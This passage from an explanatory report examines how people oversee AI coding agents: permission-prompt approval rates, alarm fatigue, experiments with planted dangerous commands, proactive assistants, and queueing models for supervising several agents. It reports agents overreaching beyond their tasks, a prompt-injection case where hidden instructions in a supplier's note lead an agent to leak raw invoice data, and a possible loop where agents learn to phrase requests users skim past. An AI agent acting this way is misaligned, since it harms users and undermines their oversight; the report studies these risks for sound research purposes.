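Hospital monitors have the same problem. In the Philadelphia intensive care unit, Bonafide and colleagues found that 76% of alarms accurately reflected the child's condition, but only 13% were actionable. A more accurate detector would do little to reduce the number of correct alarms that need no response.

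This distinction may also explain a disagreement between studies. Alahmadi and colleagues note that practitioners in earlier interviews by Kokulu and others did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Analysts who think of benign triggers as true alarms would not count them as false positives, however much time they spend on them.

Distrust of alarms can affect what people allow software to do. When attackers broke into the US retailer Target in 2013, a new security tool detected their malware. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security centres avoid automated decisions because a false alarm could disrupt the business. In their survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that a person must take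 part in detecting and analysing possible attacks. The survey predates today's AI agents, so opinions may have changed.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each one pointed to a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly. This could make it harder to automate the work by learning from past decisions, because the records would contain few reliable reasons for those decisions.

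The experiment did not compare heavy and light workloads, so it cannot show whether accuracy falls as alarms increase. Such a comparison would also have to account for pressure on analysts to close cases quickly. Some centres judge staff partly by how many cases they close, which could make analysts careless even if every alarm were worth reading.

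## Approval requests from AI agents

The language model in a coding agent cannot run commands itself. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the model writes out a proposed action, such as a command to run the tests, and the program around the model decides whether to carry it out. The program first looks for a rule the programmer has already set. If no rule allows or forbids the action, the work stops and a box appears asking the programmer for approval.

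If the programmer allows the command, the program runs it and passes the output back to the model, which proposes its next action. If they refuse, the agent has to find another approach or wait for instructions. Fixing one bug can take many such rounds, and Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from these prompts. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

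Many people therefore reduce the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 incident reports and found that users had approved every action automatically in 80 of them. In another 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

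### What a 93% approval rate shows

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and said that people who keep approving requests eventually stop paying close attention to them. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the acceptance rate.

As with the 97% figure, careful and careless reviewers could have the same approval rate. Suppose 2 of 100 requests are harmful and another 5 are harmless but unwanted, such as installing a library the programmer would rather avoid. A reviewer who refuses exactly those seven approves 93% of requests, and so does one who refuses seven at random, though the second catches only 0.14 harmful requests on average.

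The later figure of 97% doesn't show that attention fell during the year either, because the two figures may cover different users and settings. The rules people set also affect the rate by removing some requests before anyone can approve or refuse them.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. So people do refuse things when they have an opinion about them. They would probably reject more plans than commands even if they paid equal attention to both, because a plan contains many choices that a programmer could reasonably dislike, while most commands are routine steps towards something the programmer has already asked for.

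Most actions may also be easy to undo, which makes skimming more reasonable. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers appeared irreversible, although Claude made those judgements. But the programmer may also skim the rare request whose effects are permanent.

### Experiments with harmful requests

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the overall detection rate among 1,053 paid testers was 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

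The falling detection rate is consistent with fatigue, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue that built up during the session cannot explain most of the misses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking yes, and others may not have recognised the danger. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

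Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful request if the prompt leaves out the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying step.

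The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
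| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

People who saw a short description spent 16 seconds on each request, so they were probably not clicking by reflex, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Those with the fullest information approved fewer than a quarter, but they took twice as long per decision and had a higher workload. For a programmer with 30 requests a day, having the fullest information would raise the time spent answering from about 8 minutes to 17.

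Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around consequences may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could have ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organised version.

Hossain and colleagues made half of the requests unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using a real agent would. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so they would probably miss more of the unsafe requests in ordinary use.

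*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closer to testing whether fewer requests make people more careful. In its experiment, 34 people answered all 18 requests in a simulated day. Another 44 saw only 10, because a model had already allowed eight actions that the task required. Both groups saw the same seven actions that went beyond the task.

The people with fewer requests spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw everything. So neither the extra time nor the higher share of overreaching requests produced better detection. The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, though, because fatigue has little chance to build up over 18 requests in a few minutes.

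Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Among the people who saw all 18 requests, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People may have welcomed the call, even though the experiment counted it as overreach.

Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Although they usually wanted to be consulted, they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the agent then asked them about.

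None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive many or few requests of the same kind over a full working day. That comparison would show how much the number of requests matters by itself.

### From approving actions to watching the agent

In a February 2026 study of real Claude Code use, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

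Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

Automatic approval may be growing because experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours this explanation over the alternative, that people get tired of the prompts and give up on them. The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's explanation, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

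The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A programmer who approves each action can object by rejecting an approval prompt. Without those prompts, the programmer has to interrupt the agent to object, so interruptions could increase even if objections became less common.

People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people had received enough help to continue alone. Claude classified these reasons, and the common categories did not include a separate one for stopping a dangerous action.

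Both explanations could be true of the same person. A programmer might switch off the prompts because they are tiresome and then watch the agent's progress. They would catch an agent rewriting the wrong file, but might be too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

Anthropic acknowledges other possible causes. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so new users may not yet have changed the settings. Only heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

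The data come from one company's product and mostly concern software, where people can test the result before releasing it. A lawyer or doctor who lets an agent work unattended may find its mistakes much harder to spot afterwards. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people let it do more.

Still, others agree that people cannot approve everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once agents have proved reliable. Developers can also oversee agents in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), as Salerno and colleagues summarise it, identifies setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring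 it and reviewing its work afterwards.

In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that experienced users were replacing approvals with other kinds of oversight. If they were, developers who gave agents more autonomy should have more safeguards in place, but none of the 110 comparisons between autonomy in various activities and use of safeguards showed a significant association. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more of the remaining requests without close review.

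However, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. This fits the idea that people watch agents mainly to keep the work on track.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A programmer could therefore read every line of a bug fix and still have allowed the agent to read a file of passwords while working on it, which would leave no trace in the code.

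Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavier users both heard about more problems and approved more requests.

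People seem to save their attention for riskier requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 36% often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, but only 21% did so for secrets and other sensitive files. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who approve by reflex may not notice it.

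*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

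Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

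The approval rates were also far below 93%. Reviewing finished code differs from answering a prompt in the middle of other work, so the study is better evidence of how people's standards change with experience than of how they respond to permission prompts.

### How supervising agents may weaken judgement

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities people need to supervise it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". This loss would last longer than a lapse in attention, because an inattentive programmer could still recognise a dangerous command if they stopped to read it.

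They argue that the programmer wants the bug fixed but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Judging this properly means following the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the possible consequences of the next one, and this information arrives faster than the programmer can read it. The programmer falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident explanation.

People who approve an agent's actions get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. A programmer who has left all database work to an agent for a year may no longer spot the error in a database command, however carefully they read it.

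The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent has done well and train it on them. If tired users approve any request that sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training could make agents write more such requests, which users would then scrutinise even less. It would also undermine the plan to relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, if careless approvals were the evidence of reliability.

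Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened. The evidence of declining skills in their position paper comes largely from other uses of automation and AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Detection fell among Anthropic's testers within a single session, which is too short for people to lose professional skills. A better test would compare how well new and long-term users catch planted commands when both groups are rested and have equal programming experience.

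One of the paper's remedies is to make people think before they approve. They could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it is less likely to sway them. At high-stakes moments, the software could also display questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" If the request is to delete a folder, the programmer might answer that the files are all temporary, then realise they have not checked this.

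These questions would add work to a system people already find tiresome. If each answer took 20 seconds, questions on all 30 of the programmer's daily requests would take ten minutes, not counting the extra disruption to work on the design document. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Annoyed users might switch off the prompts and end up with less protection than before.

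The paper suggests limiting such questions to high-stakes moments, letting agents take some actions without approval, and grouping related changes so that people can review them together. If only two of the 30 requests needed a written reason, the programmer would spend 40 seconds a day on them.

Even then, the reasons could become a formality. Physicians at the Alabama hospital often chose a meaningless reason to get past an allergy warning, and a programmer could type "looks fine" just as easily. The paper also proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. It warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could also use to judge performance.

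## Questions and suggestions from AI assistants during work

Besides asking for approval, agents ask about the work itself, such as whether to fix a bug by patching one function or by rewriting the module around it. To answer, the programmer has to compare the two approaches and recall how the module works, which probably distracts them more from the design document than approving a familiar test command would.

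Not counting permission prompts, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches about three times as often as it stopped to seek approval, according to Anthropic's breakdown of why it stops. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

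### Suggestions nobody asked for

An assistant can also interrupt people when it doesn't need their help, for example to point out a bug or offer to write the next function. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python code for 40 minutes. The students spent half the time with a chat assistant that only replied to their messages, and half with one that also made suggestions when they paused for about five seconds or ran code that failed. Each suggestion appeared beside the code as a one-line summary, which students could open or ignore.

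Each student got one of three versions of the second assistant.

| Version | Minimum gap between routine suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Standard, with a preview of changes to the code | 20 seconds | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 12% | 47% |

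The persistent version helped students pass about as many tests as the preview version did, but fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat. Some called it distracting or annoying. Students using it opened more suggestions per task than those using the standard version (9.5 versus 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 versus 3.1), though neither difference was statistically significant. The persistent version also lacked some of the instructions that guided the model's suggestions, so students may have disliked getting worse suggestions as well as more frequent ones.

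Students may have passed more tests with the proactive assistant because it could see their code, rather than because it offered help unprompted. The ordinary chat assistant could not see the code, and one student preferred the proactive assistant for that reason. A fairer comparison would have given both assistants access to the code.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant mostly waited for a request. The second also sent messages and edited the code without being asked. The third did the same, and also showed a cursor where it was working and let students attach a conversation to a particular line.

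On a seven-point scale, students gave the assistant that waited an average disruption rating of 1.6. The two that spoke up averaged 4.6 and 3.8, the lower rating going to the one with a visible cursor and attached conversations. Those features may have helped, but the difference between the two ratings was not significant. Students needed 19 or 20 seconds to take in each response from the assistants that spoke up, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that waited, but they did not finish significantly sooner. Each program took about 17 minutes on average.

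The researchers logged 398 occasions when an assistant spoke up or acted without being asked. Students engaged with 53% of these and ignored 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or reversed it.

Timing affected how often students engaged with interventions. They engaged with 73% of those that followed a change of several lines, such as pasting in code, and 67% of those that followed a run of the program. But they ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code, although that is also a breakpoint. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed more help, and such messages can waste attention even when they are well timed.

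The assistants also treated 30 seconds without activity as a chance to help, but students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. A programmer who stops typing to work out the next step may also look idle to software. Chen and colleagues used a much shorter pause and still got good reviews for two of their versions, perhaps because a folded suggestion in a side panel demands less attention than a message or an unexpected edit.

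Debugging seems to be a good time to offer help. It accounted for 26% of all interactions in Pu and colleagues' experiment but only 7% of disruptions. Students generally wanted to be left alone while writing new code, which accounted for 33% of disruptions. That stage also had the most interactions (38%), so these figures alone do not show that help was unusually disruptive then.

Both experiments used students and short, assigned tasks. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day study of developers doing their own work, in which they often dismissed or ignored suggestions that came mid-task, such as just after they had declined an edit. It recommends tying suggestions to clear boundaries such as a failed build or a test run. In a one-week trial described in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers felt a suggestion was well timed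 if it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment. Software that detects only pauses and finished paragraphs would not detect what the writer is trying to do.

### Waiting for an agent

An agent that asks no questions can still take up attention, because someone has to wait for it. According to Anthropic, the longest one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. When people hand over a task, they often cannot tell how long it will take or whether the agent will need them partway through.

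Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of up to a few minutes, which they call "micro-waits", in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They first interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work. This occasionally helped, as when one caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but most found the record of its reasoning hard to follow and felt they were wasting time.

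Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they intended. While away, they still had to monitor the agent, because it might finish, get stuck or ask for something at any moment. One participant in the later experiment said, "your vigilance is everywhere". Participants in most interruption experiments don't have to monitor both tasks in this way.

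The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat in the same browser tab as the agent. It lists choices the agent made without being told to, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a potluck dinner, and suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask it questions or draft their next instruction while they wait, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's work. The interviewees had said they did not want pop-ups, so new suggestions appear in small text below the chat, and none appear while the user is typing to the agent. Sidecar offers more suggestions during longer waits. The researchers tried to predict the length of each wait, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

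To test Sidecar, 16 employees each spent about 15 minutes on one task with it and 15 minutes on another without it. Half made sets of short videos, and half built small web tools and games. The researchers told them to do whatever they normally would while waiting. The 119 waits had a median length of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
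|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Progress on the task while the agent worked (median, 1–7) | 2 | 5 |
| Considering ideas they would not have had alone (median, 1–7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

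The first two rows probably overstate how much more people concentrated with Sidecar. It was in the agent's tab, so someone who used it to think of a restaurant name counted as staying. Two people without Sidecar opened a second agent to brainstorm a name or a logo, and they counted as leaving. The ratings of drifting attention do not have this problem, but people knew which version was new, and five said its novelty made it more engaging.

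People using Sidecar gave slightly higher ratings for how well they understood what the agent was doing and how often they noticed choices they had not asked for. Neither increase was statistically significant, but an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. In interviews, six people said Sidecar had helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

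The median rating for mental demand doubled. People welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their task, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about distant steps were especially tiring. One person was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but a new suggestion would arrive while they were still following up the last one, leaving them in a "loop of thinking ahead". Another felt they were deciding small and big things at the same time.

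These complaints make it plausible that frequent or far-reaching suggestions raised the workload, but the experiment did not vary the suggestions' frequency or scope, or test the chat without them. Fourteen of the 16 people typed in the chat, while participants opened only 45 of the 112 suggestions, so a plain chat box might have kept people on their task with less strain.

Sidecar also suits people who have nothing else to do during a wait better than people who have other work. The participants had no other assigned work, so they were free during waits. A programmer with a design document to write could work on it during those 75 seconds, and a stream of ideas about the bug would be another distraction. One interviewee who liked the idea of support during waits still said that not every window of time needed filling.

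### Agents that ask too rarely

An agent that kept quiet would avoid most of these problems, but it would have to guess whatever it did not know. The programmer might finish the document without interruption and then find that the agent had rewritten the wrong module.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 538 tasks in desktop software, including video editing and 3D design programs. In 152 of the tasks, a language model played a user who could answer questions, interrupt or give further instructions. The agents rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 did best on these interactive tasks, completing 27.6% of them.

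Asking more questions would not have fixed most of the failures. GPT-5.4 completed only 31.6% of the other tasks, where it had the full instructions from the start, so it evidently struggled with the software too. The two sets contained different tasks, so the gap of four percentage points does not measure how much failing to ask lowered the completion rate.

Models vary greatly in how often they ask questions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with some information missing and a tool to question a simulated user, who always supplied the missing information. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three models have successors, which may behave differently.

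Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That label is debatable because every task had something missing, though agents could succeed at some of them anyway. GPT-5.2 did complete fewer tasks than Claude (3% compared with 11%). The researchers suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but if that explained the gap, one would expect Claude's questions to be more specific, and they describe Claude's as broader and GPT-5.2's as specific. Because the models also differ in many other ways, the comparison is weak evidence about whether asking helps.

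What an agent is told about the user also affects how often it asks questions. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed. It asked an average of 0.99 questions per attempt when the user was waiting and the missing information was critical, compared with 0.22 when the user was busy and the information was not essential. Part of that gap comes from the difference in how important the missing information was. With a waiting user, the agent got further with its tasks but gained less from each question.

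In *Asking What Matters* (2026), coding agents asked a simulated user questions before starting work. Their performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose, partly because some of the answers were irrelevant or unusable. Questions about behaviour that a user could observe were easier to answer. For example, a programmer can say what should happen when someone clicks a button, but may not know what value a variable holds at that moment.

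Simulated users make such experiments easy to run and repeat, but they don't lose their place in a document or get tired of answering, so the results can show how much a question helps an agent but not how much it disrupts or tires a person.

### When an answer is most useful

Suppose someone asks an agent for a quarterly report without saying whether they mean calendar or fiscal quarters. The answer would save a lot of work at the second step but much less at the thirtieth. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer:

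*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × [1 − *C*(*t*)]

Here *V*(*t*) is how much an answer at time *t* improves the chance of success, *V*(0) is the improvement from an answer at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an answer at the start would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, *V*(0) is 40 percentage points. Once three-quarters of the agent's actions depend on the missing information, an answer can add at most 10 points.

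To measure the effect of timing, the researchers removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it later, in a message worded as if the user had just remembered it. They tested five points for supplying it, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the same agent needed with full instructions. They used 84 task variants and four models, in more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent did not know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it did not know which data or source to use.

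| Task and missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tool-use tasks, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

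In the short tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal was nearly as useful as full instructions when it came 10% of the way through the task, but it had lost three-quarters of its value by 30%. Information about the input helped less at first, and its value declined more gradually.

According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this. Even at the 90% point, an answer about the goal raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. One likely reason is that the formula assumes an agent cannot undo what it has done, whereas it can usually rewrite code. A few code-repair tasks needed only one action, so in those tasks all five answers arrived at the same moment, which hides some of the effect of timing. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

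These figures are best read as upper limits because the agents did not have to notice that something was missing or think of the right question, which they would have to do in ordinary use.

When the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. That conclusion depends heavily on other kinds of task, because the timing of information about the goal made no clear difference in the office tasks where they observed the models' questions. Those office tasks were so hard that even agents with full instructions about the goal succeeded only 20% of the time.

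An early question about the goal is also less disruptive for the programmer. It arrives just after they have written the instruction, when they are still thinking about the bug and have not yet returned to the document. The same question 20 minutes later would interrupt them mid-paragraph and could also mean throwing away work.

An agent cannot ask some questions early. For example, it learns that there are two ways to fix the bug only after it has read the code. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can continue with other parts of the work while it waits for an answer. The programmer could then finish the paragraph before replying without delaying the whole job.

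## Supervising several AI agents at once

A programmer who has one agent fixing a bug can start a second on another bug and a third on the test suite. Even if each agent asks for attention no more often than before, the programmer now gets requests from all three. They also have to remember what each agent is doing while keeping track of their own work, such as a design document they are writing.

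### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before AI agents existed. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long the person must then spend getting it working well again (interaction time).

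fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each AI agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, a programmer can supervise six agents, attending to the other five while the first one works.

The programmer could supervise at most six agents, because six at two minutes each would fill the 12-minute cycle, leaving no time for the document. With three agents, half of each cycle would be free.

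For an AI agent, neglect time usually ends when the agent stops with a question or a result. It can also end without any signal, if the agent misunderstands the task and keeps working on the wrong thing. The programmer therefore has to keep checking on agents that haven't asked for attention.

Fan-out does not necessarily rise when agents can work alone for longer. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Code was completing about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. If neglect time doubled from 10 minutes to 20 and interaction time stayed at two minutes, fan-out would rise from 6 to 11. But twice as much work may take twice as long to check, and if interaction time also doubled, to four minutes, fan-out would stay at 6.

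### What waiting adds

The formula works only if the agents take turns. In practice, two may stop at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. In the simplest random queue:

average time to an answer = 60 ÷ (*c* − *q*) minutes

Here *c* is the number of requests the programmer could answer in an hour without a break, and *q* is the number that arrive each hour. If answers take two minutes, *c* is 30. At 15 requests an hour, an agent gets its answer after four minutes on average, including two minutes waiting for the programmer to start. At 27 requests an hour, it gets its answer after 20 minutes on average. An 80% increase in requests makes the delay five times as long because the programmer has little spare time to catch up after several requests arrive together.

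In this queueing model, requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Answers take two minutes on average, but many are shorter and a few are much longer. The programmer handles requests one at a time in the order they arrive, does nothing else while any are waiting, and never hurries or tires. Even at 15 requests an hour, when the programmer is free half the time, each free stretch averages only four minutes.

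Switching between agents lengthens the queue because the programmer needs time to remember what each agent was working on. If that adds a minute to the two minutes each request takes, the programmer can answer at most 20 requests an hour. When 15 requests arrive an hour, the average time to an answer then triples to 12 minutes, and when 27 arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing.

The queue model is too pessimistic in assuming that requests keep coming however many are already waiting. An agent that has stopped to ask something usually asks nothing more until it gets an answer. The next table accounts for this by assuming a fixed number of agents, each of which works alone for ten minutes on average between requests, and a programmer who takes two minutes on average to answer each request.

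| Agents | Share of time the programmer is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of agents working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 2.8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 4.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 14.1 minutes | 5.0 |

Going from 6 agents to 12 adds only one working agent on average, while the time an agent takes to get an answer nearly triples. The programmer can restart one agent every two minutes, and each then runs for ten minutes, so on average no more than five can be working at once, however many there are.

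### Experiments with robots and missiles

In experiments, giving people more machines to control improved results up to a point and then worsened them. In a 2009 study, *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues had people search for disaster victims with simulated robots. People who had to both steer the robots and control their cameras did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase, and they achieved less per robot.

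Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested more independent machines in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles, already in flight, to urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, people did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance begins to suffer once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the programmer in the example should supervise at most four agents, because a fifth would keep them busy just over 70% of the time.

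The 70% threshold may not apply to AI agents. The missiles and the decisions about them were all alike, whereas a programmer's agents may be working on unrelated bugs. Remembering the details of each bug would add to the interaction time, so the programmer might start to struggle at a smaller number of agents than the threshold suggests.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the time drones spend waiting for the operator to the fan-out formula. In a simulation of one person supervising several drones, this lowered their estimates of how many the person could handle by up to 67%. The biggest cause of waiting was that operators did not realise a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed help only in exceptional cases, these lapses lowered the estimate by 36%.

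People who use AI agents can easily have the same kind of lapse. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes an agent that asks a question in an editor its user closed an hour ago, then does nothing until the user happens to find the question.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how work changed as the company's employees began to run many agents. It draws on employment records, calendars, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the agents employees directed ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express's *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

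Six agent hours may include less than six hours of work. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers left out waits only if they lasted more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits seem to count as agent hours. The researchers also assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week, so the true ratio would be lower if employees worked longer weeks.

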